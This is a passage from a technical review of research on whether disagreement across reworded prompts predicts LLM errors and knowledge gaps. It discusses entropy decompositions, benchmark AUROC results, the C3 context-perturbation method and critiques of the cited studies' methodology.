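They tracked both quantities through the layers of 11 small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, pictures of the same class mostly moved closer together. However, they scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, which limits the distance between any two to at most 2. The language model's vectors weren't scaled, so part of the growth in distance could come from vectors being longer in the late layers. They got better evidence by forcing Δh to zero at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced sensitivity to the prompt.

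Their results also support the point about s. On open-ended instructions given to Qwen1.5 4B, typing errors moved the representation most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then by replacing words with equivalents. Reordering the words in a prompt template moved it more than swapping in a synonym. A check that uses close synonyms therefore probably has a smaller s than one that adds typing errors, and it will find more agreement for the same model on the same question.

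If narrow margins cause flips, the spread of a model's probabilities under a single wording should predict which answers will flip under others. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found this in medical models that answer questions about images. On a set of chest X-rays, the entropy of a fine-tuned model's answer to one wording predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.823. Removing rewordings that altered the clinical question barely changed the result. Before fine-tuning, the model changed its answer on 74% of predictions and was still right on 78.7%. Many of its correct answers must therefore have had narrow margins.

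A wide margin doesn't imply knowledge either. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that a model gave an average probability of at least 0.95, or a margin of about 2.9 or more. Within that group, agreement across ten resamplings hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The entropy of the last layer's probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, so those probabilities contain some information that a count of answers leaves out. This experiment repeated the question without rewording it. In the noise-and-margin theory, though, rewordings with s near 1 would produce roughly the same high confidence, so agreement among them would also hardly separate right answers from wrong ones.

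### Splitting the entropy

When answers to several wordings scatter, the model may be unsure under each wording, or it may be sure of different answers under different wordings. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separate these cases with a standard identity from information theory. It requires several sampled answers to each wording, which give a distribution qᵢ over answers for wording i. With n wordings and an average distribution q̄,

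H(q̄) = (1/n) Σ H(qᵢ) + (1/n) Σ KL(qᵢ ‖ q̄).

H is entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The average of the H(qᵢ) is the within-wording part of the total, and the average divergence is the between-wording part, which is zero when every wording produces the same distribution.

For a question with two possible answers, a model might assign probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) under one wording and (0.1, 0.9) under another. The average of the two distributions is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each distribution alone has an entropy of −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from the disagreement between the wordings.

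| Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Total (bits) | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the middle row, the model is guessing, with no preference under either wording. This is about as clear a sign of ignorance as probabilities can give, but the between-wording part is zero. It is also zero in the bottom row, whether the favoured answer is right or wrong.

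The detector of Zhao and colleagues behaves differently because it uses greedy decoding, which returns only the top answer. Suppose the probabilities are (0.51, 0.49) under one wording and (0.49, 0.51) under the other. The between-wording part is then about 0.0003 bits, yet the greedy answers are opposite and their entropy is 1 bit. Magnifying such small differences helps the detector catch guessing, but it also makes a guess look the same as a firm conflict between wordings.

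Like semantic entropy, the split requires grouping answers by meaning first. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example. One prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, and a rewording gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the two phrases mean the same thing, and their combined probability is 0.60 both times. If the remaining 0.40 is treated as a single outcome, the between-wording part is about 0.08 bits when the phrases are counted separately and zero when they are grouped by meaning.

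### What the split found in practice

Cox and colleagues call the between-wording part "epistemic", the usual term for uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and the within-wording part "aleatoric", the term for randomness that no amount of learning removes. Both names come from a version of the identity in which the distributions belong to different models, or to different settings of one model's parameters. Cox and colleagues replace the models with wordings, which keeps the algebra the same but changes the justification for the names. Models that have learned a fact should agree on it, so disagreement among them suggests that they haven't learned it. For wordings, experiments are needed to show that disagreement also suggests a lack of knowledge. Cox and colleagues also describe the between-wording part as uncertainty due to prompt sensitivity.

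In their experiments, they replaced entropy with variance so that nearly matching answers would count as close. They turned each answer into a vector and split the total variance into the average variance within wordings and the variance between the wordings' averages. They collected a fixed total of 12 answers per question from GPT-3.5, using 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 web search questions from Natural Questions.

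Total variance predicted wrong answers better when the 12 answers to each question were spread over several wordings. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.835 with all 12 answers from one wording and 0.874 with three answers from each of four wordings. On Natural Questions, the AUROC rose from 0.692 with one wording to 0.720 with two answers from each of six wordings. So rewording added something that more sampling of one wording did not, contrary to what Yang and colleagues conceded, although nobody rescaled the samples here.

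The two parts of the variance were almost equally useful. With four wordings on TriviaQA, the between-wording part alone scored 0.870 and the within-wording part 0.869. If the first measured missing knowledge and the second only sampling noise, the first should have scored much higher. Both probably reflect narrow margins, which make an answer easy to change by rewording the question or sampling again.

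A comparison of two versions of Llama 2 7B is harder to reconcile with the "epistemic" label. The chat version is the base version with further training on human feedback. Moving from one wording to six raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. The between-wording share of the variance was also larger in the chat version. With two wordings and six answers each, it was 38% for chat and 34% for base on TriviaQA, and 32% and 26% on Natural Questions. If wording had no effect, the share would be about 17%, because averages of six random answers differ by chance. The more natural explanation is that training on human feedback made the model more sensitive to phrasing, since such training is unlikely to have erased many trivia facts. Cox and colleagues also interpret the results this way, but they leave open whether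 the training also changed how the model stores and retrieves knowledge.

### The same formula with the labels reversed

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, had used the same identity earlier, but with the aleatoric and epistemic labels reversed. Their method adds clarifications to a question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one version might specify the United States and another France. If the answers differ between versions, the original question was ambiguous, so they call the between-version part of the uncertainty aleatoric. They attribute any uncertainty that remains once the question is clear to the model's lack of knowledge.

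There is no contradiction as long as the clarifications have different correct answers and the rewordings all have the same one, as intended. But a rewording can accidentally change the question's meaning and so act as a clarification, and a detector can't recognise this from the answers alone.

Leftover uncertainty can fail to reveal missing knowledge. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) keeps Hou and colleagues' labels but notes that the term supposed to measure missing knowledge is zero whenever the model gives one stable answer to each clarification. A model that repeats the same false name every time would therefore have no knowledge gap by this measure.

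Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, raise the opposite objection, that a perfect predictor asked to call a coin toss would still have leftover uncertainty, although it lacks no knowledge. They split the expected error into three parts: what a clarification would remove, what a better model would remove, and what nothing would remove. Their method needs to compare several models to estimate the second part. With a single fixed model the estimate is always zero, but they stress that this doesn't mean the model has no gaps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any deployed language model, since it is a single set of parameters. No algebra applied to one model's answers can isolate what it doesn't know, so reading the result as a measure of missing knowledge has to be justified by something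 outside the formula.

Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. Vashurin and colleagues tested an ensemble of fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model on 830 unambiguous questions, measuring how well each part of the uncertainty detected wrong answers. Disagreement among the versions has the best theoretical claim to represent missing knowledge, but it was a mediocre guide to errors, with an AUROC of 0.68. The leftover part scored 0.81 and the clarification part 0.53. Total entropy, computed without clarifications, scored higher than all three, at 0.84.

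### Blaming the question

In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) dispute the rewording check's central assumption. They attribute disagreement across rewordings to the input and call it "input ambiguity". They attribute disagreement among variants of the model to a knowledge gap, and disagreement among repeated samples to decoding randomness. They calculate a semantic entropy for each source while holding the other two fixed. The three entropies don't add up to a total, and they warn that the sources overlap.

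For the input score, GPT-5-nano wrote five rewordings of each question and the model answered them greedily. To make model variants, they trained five LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. The adapters saw the same training questions and differed only in their random seeds. The AUROC for predicting wrong answers came out as follows:

| What varies | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B |
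|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings ("input") | 0.705 | 0.761 | 0.518 | 0.334 |
| Model variants ("knowledge") | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Random samples ("decoding") | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.383 |

The arithmetic results deserve little weight. Two of the scores for Gemma are far below chance, and the calibration errors for the rewording score exceed 0.9, which almost certainly means the grading or the scaling of the scores went wrong. The paper also describes two different rules for marking an answer correct.

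On trivia, the knowledge score did no better than chance, while the ambiguity score worked well. This is more likely because the five variants barely differed than because models get trivia wrong from unclear questions and hardly ever from missing facts. The variants shared all of their original training and then trained for one pass over the same data, so they would tend to repeat each other's mistakes. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that ensemble members lose diversity as they share more of their training, and names this as a limitation of LoRA ensembles in particular.

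Models with separate origins make a better comparison. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) sampled answers from several open models of similar size and found that disagreement between them reliably exposed confident errors that checking one model's consistency had missed. But the evidence is mixed. When Vashurin and colleagues used four different models, disagreement among them reached an AUROC of only 0.54 on the unambiguous questions. If two models disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't identify which.

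The label "input ambiguity" fits poorly even in Taparia and colleagues' own example, which asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. The five rewordings say "debuted", "opened" or "had its US premiere", and one asks for a "creation" instead of a musical. None leaves much doubt about what the user wants, yet the answers varied enough to give a score of 0.72. Asking the user for clarification, which they suggest for a high input score, would not help because the missing information is the title of the musical.

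The noise-and-margin theory explains why the label is hard to settle. An answer flips when the noise from the wording exceeds the margin between the candidate answers, so every flip depends on both the question and the model. A rough wording may have flipped an answer that the model had stored quite firmly, or a mild one may have flipped a guess. To attribute a flip to either the question or the model, a researcher needs to measure the other separately.

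Combining the two scores still helps find errors, whatever the scores are called. Taparia and colleagues divided the TriviaQA questions into thirds by rewording score and again by sampling score. The error rate was 17% for questions in the lowest third on both scores and 83% for those in the highest third on both.

### From a flag to the chance of a gap

Suppose disagreement is more common on questions the model can't answer, but also occurs on questions it can. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model can't answer a question flagged for disagreement. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

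A user asks a model 1,000 questions, and the model does not know the answers to 30% of them. Its answers to different rewordings disagree on 80% of these gaps and on 25% of the questions whose answers it knows.

| | Answers disagree | Answers agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Known | 175 | 525 | 700 |
| Total | 415 | 585 | 1,000 |

Of the 415 flagged questions, 240 are gaps:

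P(gap | disagreement) = (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.58

Disagreement raises the chance of a gap from 30% to 58%, and agreement lowers it to about 10%. The flag is informative, but the model knows the answer to 42% of the flagged questions. This imaginary check has an AUROC of 0.775, counting ties as half, so a check can have a respectable AUROC and still produce many false alarms.

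The result also depends on how often the model has gaps. If only 10% of the questions were gaps and the check behaved as before, 26% of the flagged questions would be gaps. Each flag is therefore less reliable for a model that knows more, unless its answers also vary less between rewordings.

When 30% of questions are gaps, flagging every gap would raise the share of flagged questions that are real gaps only from 58% to 63%. Cutting disagreement on known questions from 25% to 10% would instead raise it to 77%. In this example, reducing disagreement on known questions helps more than catching more gaps.

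## Benchmark tests: does disagreement predict wrong answers?

That calculation used made-up rates. To measure the real ones, a researcher would have to know which questions a model gets wrong because it lacks the knowledge. Researchers using benchmark tests instead check whether the model's answer matches an answer key, which is easier.

The researcher gives each question with a known answer a disagreement score. Separately, a program or another model grades the tested model's answer. AUROC or PR-AUC then measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. This method therefore uses wrong answers as a proxy for knowledge gaps.

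Studies differ in which answer they grade, so the same model with the same disagreement can get different AUROCs. Zhao and colleagues grade the answer to the original question. Yang and colleagues grade the most common answer across the rewordings, which may differ from the original answer. A third option is to sample many answers and count the question as right if at least half of them are correct.

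### The first results

The earliest tests used models that are long out of date, so their results are mostly of historical interest. Zhao and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 13B on six datasets. They reworded questions in the ordinary sense only for FaVIQ and ComQA, the two sets of factual questions. For the other four, they shuffled answer options or swapped names. For comparison, they also asked each question ten times in its original wording.

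The table shows PR-AUC out of 100 for both factual sets and one arithmetic set, SVAMP. The rewording column leaves out atypicality, so it measures disagreement alone.

| Model and questions | Guessing | Resampling | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ComQA | 23.0 | 37.3 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4, FaVIQ | 37.7 | 51.3 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT, ComQA | 27.1 | 31.8 | 42.9 |
| ChatGPT, FaVIQ | 46.0 | 57.1 | 59.7 |
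| Vicuna-13B, ComQA | 35.3 | 50.8 | 60.9 |
| Vicuna-13B, FaVIQ | 31.6 | 24.4 | 30.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, ComQA | 37.3 | 65.3 | 52.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, FaVIQ | 31.4 | 59.2 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4, SVAMP (names swapped) | 7.1 | 26.0 | 24.8 |

Disagreement usually predicted errors much better than guessing did, except for Vicuna on FaVIQ, where both rewording and resampling did worse than guessing. The rewording score beat resampling in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. Five of the eight losses came from Llama 2, possibly because it was bad at writing and comparing rewordings. Adding atypicality for the two open models raises the number of wins to 20.

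These comparisons are less reliable than the decimal places make them look. Each test set had 200 questions, and GPT-4 got about 7% of SVAMP wrong, so its scores there depend on roughly 14 wrong answers. With so few, a 1.2-point gap between two methods is meaningless. GPT-4 graded the free-form answers, including its own. The comparison was also uneven, because the rewording score came from a program fitted to graded questions, while the resampling score was a single raw number.

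Yang and colleagues reported results that look more impressive. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, agreement across rewordings separated Mistral-7B's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.85 for the two best kinds of rewording, synonym replacement and expansion. The baseline could only score 0.5, because it gives every answer 100% confidence and so doesn't rank them. A more useful comparison is with an older method that adds a weak hint, such as "I vaguely remember the answer is" followed by a random option. It scored 0.695.

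The other problem is that these two kinds of rewording lower accuracy from 74% to about 60%, as described earlier. This drop may have raised the AUROC. If a bad rewording makes the answers to a question disagree and turns a right answer into a wrong one, the disagreement makes the new error easy to detect.

The Brier score takes both effects into account. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, here added up over the answer options, and lower is better. On ARC-Challenge, blindly trusting Mistral's original answers gave 0.517, and expansion improved this only slightly, to 0.509. On the simpler ARC-Easy questions, the AUROC rose to between 0.93 and 0.95, but all four kinds of rewording had a worse Brier score (0.297 to 0.381) than blind trust (0.269). The Llama 2 models made more mistakes, and rewording improved their Brier scores much more. For the 13B version on ARC-Challenge,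 the score fell from 0.983 to between 0.714 and 0.727.

Users of the method could avoid most of this problem by keeping the original answer and using the rewordings only to score it, as Zhao and colleagues do with their agreement score.

### Questions about images

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, applied the idea to models that answer questions about pictures. They give the image and the model's answer to a second model, which writes questions that should lead to that answer. They then count how many of up to five such questions get the same answer.

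Many of these questions do not reword the original question. For a surfing photo and the answer "waves", the second model wrote "why is the water white?" and "what is crashing in the background?" Accuracy still tended to rise with agreement on all three datasets, though the link was weakest on AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to make such models answer wrongly.

*Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers instead of abstaining, measured at a fixed error rate among those answers. On OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, the BLIP model could answer 25% of the questions at a 20% error rate when it abstained based on its own confidence. Among questions where all five extra answers agreed, coverage was 44% at the same error rate.

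The 44% is a share of only the questions with five matching answers, so it can't be compared directly with coverage of the whole dataset. (Coverage within these groups reaches 100% at higher error rates, so it can't be a share of the whole dataset.) About 40% of OK-VQA questions had five matching answers, and 44% of 40% is about 18% of the dataset. Someone who first required full agreement and then applied the confidence threshold would therefore answer fewer questions at the same error rate than someone who used confidence alone. On AdVQA, full agreement did not raise coverage even within the group. At a 30% error rate, BLIP's coverage was 9% overall and 4% among the questions with full agreement.

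Agreement is therefore more useful when no confidence score is available, which is the situation Khan and Fu had in mind. Their study also raises the possibility that the extra questions can expose a fragile answer without being faithful rewordings.

### Rewording against asking the same question again

Resampling is cheaper and can't change the meaning of the question. To justify its extra cost, rewording has to find errors that resampling misses.

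Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *SAC3* that disagreement does predict wrong answers. They identify two kinds of error that checking a model's self-consistency can't reliably catch. They address question-level errors by asking equivalent questions, and model-level errors by comparing the model's answers with those of a different model.

A hypothetical case shows why rewording a question could reveal errors that resampling often misses. Suppose a model gives a wrong name 95% of the time under the user's wording, but half of all equivalent wordings produce the right name. Ten answers sampled with the user's wording would all give the wrong name 60% of the time. Greedy answers to ten random rewordings would all match only about 0.2% of the time.

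Errors that survive resampling are common in some settings. *The Alignment Paradox* reports that more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten resamplings. The experiment didn't test whether rewording the questions would have changed those answers.

Several studies have compared the two methods directly. The table collects their AUROCs, including two that came up earlier in connection with theory.

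| Study | Model and questions | Same wording | Several wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.874 |
| Cox and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Taparia and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.731 | 0.705 |
| Taparia and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.761 |
| Yang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.600 | 0.820 to 0.864 |
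| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.602 | 0.620 to 0.690 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, ARC-Challenge | 0.753 | 0.669 to 0.743 |

Cox and colleagues ran the fairest of these tests, because they used 12 answers per question whether or not they reworded it. Rewording did modestly better.

The rows from Yang and colleagues use random sampling in both columns, and the ranges cover the four kinds of rewording. On all three of their datasets, adding any kind of rewording to the sampling raised the AUROC for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B but lowered it for Llama 2 13B. With greedy decoding, only one of the four kinds beat plain resampling for Llama 2 13B on each dataset, and it was not the same one on all three.

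The noise-and-margin theory offers a partial explanation. When Yang and colleagues resampled Mistral-7B, its calibration error was about as large as its error rate, which means that its answers nearly always agreed. Agreement that barely varies does little to separate right answers from wrong ones, so rewording had a lot to add. Llama 2 13B's answers already varied under sampling, so the extra noise from rewording mostly blurred an existing signal. The theory fits Llama 2 7B less well, since its answers also varied under sampling and rewording still helped.

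If this is right, rewording improves on resampling mainly when the model's sampled answers are too uniform. Raising the temperature might provide part of the same benefit.

### Putting a neutral sentence in front

A much larger comparison seems to favour resampling. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested 16 models on six benchmarks. They also introduced a third method, cross-contextual consistency or C3, which leaves the question alone and puts an unrelated but on-topic sentence in front of it. These are the average AUROCs:

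| Benchmark | Resampling | Rewording | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU statistics (school exam) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |

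On all six, C3 ranks first and rewording ranks below resampling. Asking the models to state their confidence does worst, with scores near 0.5.

The results for individual models give a reason to distrust the rewording column. On SVAMP, switching from resampling to rewording raises the calibration error by 0.015 and lowers the AUROC and both precision-recall scores by 0.020 each for all 16 models. On SimpleQA and HumanEval, the size of the shift varies between models, but within each model all four measures shift by the same amount, to within 0.001. For nearly every model, the AUROC gap between the two methods is practically the same on the statistics exam as on the biographies, although one task is multiple choice and the other is writing about people's lives. GPT-4.1's AUROC falls by 0.041 on both tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B's falls by 0.010 on both.

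Separate measurements wouldn't line up like this. Whatever the cause, the rewording figures on those five benchmarks can't count as independent evidence that rewording is worse.

CommonsenseQA doesn't show the pattern. It is the only usable comparison of the six, and it shows no clear difference between the two methods. Resampling has the higher AUROC for ten models and rewording for five, with one tie. Rewording has a slightly higher precision-recall score for finding wrong answers, at 0.484 compared with 0.461 for resampling.

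#### How C3 works

Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, the procedure might present the sentence "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." GPT-4.1 writes these sentences under instructions to stay on topic, use other names and numbers, and neither support nor contradict any answer. A filter removes sentences that are too similar to earlier ones.

Wu and colleagues sample 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to the same question with various sentences in front of it. They use a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge which answers match. The score depends on three shares of matching pairs: a, among answers to the plain question; b, among answers to the question with a sentence in front; and c, among pairs with one answer from each set.

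C3 = 1 − ½ (a + b − 2c)

If a model always answers X, with or without the extra sentence, all three shares and C3 are 1. If it always answers X to the plain question and always Y with the extra sentence in front, a and b are 1, while c and C3 are 0.

If a model guesses at random among ten names in both settings, a, b and c are all about 0.1, and C3 is again 1. Plain resampling would give this model an agreement score of 0.1 and flag it, but its C3 score indicates perfect consistency because it guesses the same way in both settings.

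This is hard to reconcile with the reported results. Models get most SimpleQA questions wrong, and if many of those errors were scattered guesses, C3 should give them high scores and be badly calibrated. But its calibration error was 0.166, much lower than resampling's 0.393. Wu and colleagues mention normalising all scores to between 0 and 1, so a further rescaling step might explain the discrepancy.

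They also tried a simpler version that uses only c, the share of matches between the two sets. For the guessing model, it gives 0.1, as it should. On SimpleQA, it had an AUROC of 0.813 and a calibration error of 0.155, so the advantage over resampling doesn't depend on the odd formula.

#### Why it might work

Wu and colleagues explain the ranking by arguing that resampling fails because a model can get stuck on the same wrong answer, and rewording fails because the model that writes the rewordings sometimes changes the meaning. A neutral sentence, they say, avoids both problems because it disturbs the model without changing the question. Answers based on real knowledge stay the same, while invented ones shift.

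The part about disturbance has some support. When Wu and colleagues replaced the on-topic sentences with random snippets of web text, the AUROC on SimpleQA fell only from 0.823 to 0.801. Sentences written by Qwen3-8B did as well as those by GPT-4.1, with an AUROC of 0.833. The content of the added text apparently matters little. This fits both the noise-and-margin theory, in which any disturbance will flip a narrow preference, and the loose "rewordings" of Khan and Fu.

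The part about rewording has much weaker support. The comparison it is meant to explain is mostly unusable, and the researchers describe no check that their rewordings kept the original meaning. Faghih and colleagues also showed with their filters that drift in meaning is fairly easy to control for short factual questions. A fair test would compare C3 with rewordings that had passed similar filters.

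Some of C3's lead may also come from having more data, since it uses answers from both settings, while the resampling score uses only answers to the plain question. On SimpleQA, C3 had a higher AUROC than resampling for ten models but a lower one for five, including GPT-4.1 (0.742 against 0.762) and both Gemini models.

The claim about knowledge goes furthest beyond the data. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's output is stable when the model "knows" a fact, but they compared stability only with whether the answers were right, not with any record of what the model had learned.

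### Combining many signals

A detector can combine several signals if no single one is good enough. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) calculated 31 measures for each question and trained a classifier to predict errors from them. The measures include the entropy of resampled answers, token probabilities, the match between a direct answer and one reached step by step, and the match between the answers to the original question and to a single rewording. All the answers came from one model, Mistral-7B.

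The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81 on questions pooled from seven datasets, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. Bera and colleagues conclude that hallucination has many dimensions and that no single signal captures it.

The same classifier did much worse on each dataset separately. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to 0.75 on TruthfulQA. The pooled score is higher because error rates differ between datasets. Mistral-7B got 27% of BoolQ wrong and 85% of MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. A classifier can therefore score well on the pooled data by identifying which dataset a question comes from.

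A rule that used only the name of the dataset, and nothing about the model's answers, would have an AUROC of about 0.78, based on the dataset sizes and error rates that Bera and colleagues list. (The listed sizes add up to 6,017 questions, but the paper gives the total as 7,617.) The researchers rescaled each measure within each dataset, which should hide some of the differences between datasets, and the pooled classifier also had more data to learn from. Still, most of the gap between 0.595 and 0.81 could have come from recognising datasets.

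The semantic entropy baseline also looks unusually weak. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85 on TriviaQA with three newer small models, while BEACON's full set of measures scored 0.65 on the same benchmark. The models differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that a single measure is hopeless. Semantic entropy scored only 0.61 to 0.71 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, so the type of question matters at least as much as the method.

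BEACON's results are also uncertain because its grading may have marked correct answers as wrong. A program accepted an answer only if the answer's numerical representation had a similarity of at least 0.85 to that of a reference answer, and a correct answer in a long sentence could easily score lower.

In BEACON, agreement with the reworded question ranked 11th of the 31 measures by importance, contributing 2.6%, while the top three were all entropies over repeated answers. This is weak evidence against rewording, because BEACON used one rewording per question and 25 resampled answers. Also, when several measures carry similar information, most of the importance tends to go to whichever one the classifier happens to use first.

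### Reasoning models and stronger models

All the results for rewording so far come from models that answer more or less directly. Many newer models first write out a long chain of reasoning, which may change how well agreement across rewordings predicts a correct answer.

For direct answers, agreement among repeated samples used to be the best simple signal. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) compared this signal with the model's stated confidence and perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's text is under its own predictions. With Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, agreement had the highest AUROC and the lowest calibration error on two sets of mathematics problems and on Natural Questions.

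The ranking is different in reasoning models. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence and agreement both improved with more samples, but agreement consistently lagged behind stated confidence. The title of a study of open-weight models, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), suggests a reason. If reasoning leads a model to the same wrong answer each time, resampling won't reveal the error.

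These three studies repeated the question in the same words. Zhang and colleagues' argument implies that rewording should help most here, since it could break a pattern that resampling leaves intact. But under the noise-and-margin theory, if long reasoning widens the margin between the answer and its competitors, a new wording won't change the answer either. Testing these two explanations would require an experiment that compares rewording with resampling in a reasoning model, using the same number of answers for each.

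Because of the cost, Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only on the statistics exam. They used these runs to show that newer models tend to have higher C3 scores. A higher score means that a model's answers are more stable, not that stability predicts correctness better.

They do report that C3 becomes a better guide as models get larger. In the Llama family this is true on arithmetic, where the AUROC rises from 0.881 for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, to 0.945 for the largest, with 405 billion. It rises on the biographies too. On SimpleQA it goes the other way:

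| Llama model | Resampling, SimpleQA | C3, SimpleQA | C3, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.798 | 0.942 | 0.881 |
| 3B | 0.956 | 0.947 | 0.856 |
| 8B | 0.750 | 0.806 | 0.907 |
| 70B | 0.834 | 0.890 | 0.943 |
| 405B | 0.635 | 0.674 | 0.945 |

The smallest models answer so few SimpleQA questions correctly that their scores depend on a few cases, and the 70B model does not fit the trend. But SimpleQA is the closest of the six benchmarks to a pure test of stored facts, and the largest Llama model has the lowest score on it with both methods. GPT-4.1 also scores below the average of the 16 models. This may be because a stronger model makes fewer wild guesses, and its remaining errors are more often wrong answers it gives consistently.

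### What an answer key leaves open

All of these scores measure how well disagreement predicts wrong answers. This differs from how well it detects missing knowledge, since a model can answer incorrectly despite having the relevant knowledge, or correctly without it.

Zhao and colleagues discuss an arithmetic problem that is a clear case of the former. Nell gives some of her cards to Jeff and keeps 376 of one kind and 111 baseball cards. The problem asks how many more of the first kind she now has, so the answer is 265. It also gives the number of cards she started with, which is irrelevant, and ChatGPT failed the problem. The question contained every fact ChatGPT needed, but the researchers still call the question "unknown".

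The proxy is more plausible for factual questions. Zhao and colleagues counted web search results for questions that ChatGPT got right and wrong. On Google, the wrong ones averaged about 7.5 million results and the right ones about 10.9 million. On Bing, the averages were about 1.3 million and 2.6 million. A model sees less text about obscure subjects, so some of these errors probably come from missing knowledge. But the averages differ by a factor of about two at most, and the number of search results is only a rough indication of what was in ChatGPT's training data.

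Lucky guesses cause the opposite problem. On a test of 1,000 questions with four options each, a model that knows 600 answers and guesses the other 400 will get about 100 of the guesses right. It is then marked right on 700 questions, and one in seven of those answers is a guess. A perfect detector of ignorance would flag all 400 guesses, but the benchmark would count 100 of those flags as false alarms, giving the detector an AUROC of 0.93. A detector that scored higher would predict marks better but would be worse at detecting what the model doesn't know.

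Errors that depend on the wording are a more serious problem for this method in particular. Suppose a model has stored a fact, and most wordings bring it out, but the user's wording doesn't. The model's answer is wrong, its answers to the rewordings disagree with it, and the benchmark counts this as a successful detection. If every error in a test were like this, the rewording check could have an AUROC close to 1 without finding any knowledge gaps.

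## Wording experiments: how answers and verdicts change with phrasing

Researchers can count errors that depend on the wording by rewording questions with known answers and checking how often the result changes. They can test a method's verdict that a model doesn't know an answer in the same way, by making a harmless change to the prompt and checking whether the verdict stays the same.

### Steady totals, unsteady answers

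In one of the more careful counts, Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models random samples from four benchmarks: 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. The rewordings had passed the filters described earlier, and the models answered under deterministic decoding. On the two factual sets, a panel of four models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed.

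GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of SimpleQA right in the original wording, and taking the most common label across wordings gave 38.4%. Although these totals nearly match, 13.9% of the questions changed label between the original and the majority, and 29.7% of the sets of rewordings contained conflicting labels.

The total number of correct answers hardly changed because the gains and losses cancelled out. Of the 1,040 graded questions, GPT-4.1 now missed about 45 that it had answered correctly (11.3% of those) and correctly answered about 46 that it had missed (7.2% of those).

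In the remaining 54 or so of the roughly 145 questions that changed label, GPT-4.1 switched between a wrong answer and declining. Such switches make up most of the changes in weaker models. For GPT-3.5, they account for about three quarters of the label changes, which affected 21.8% of SimpleQA questions. This differs from giving two conflicting names, because one of the two responses is already an admission of not knowing.

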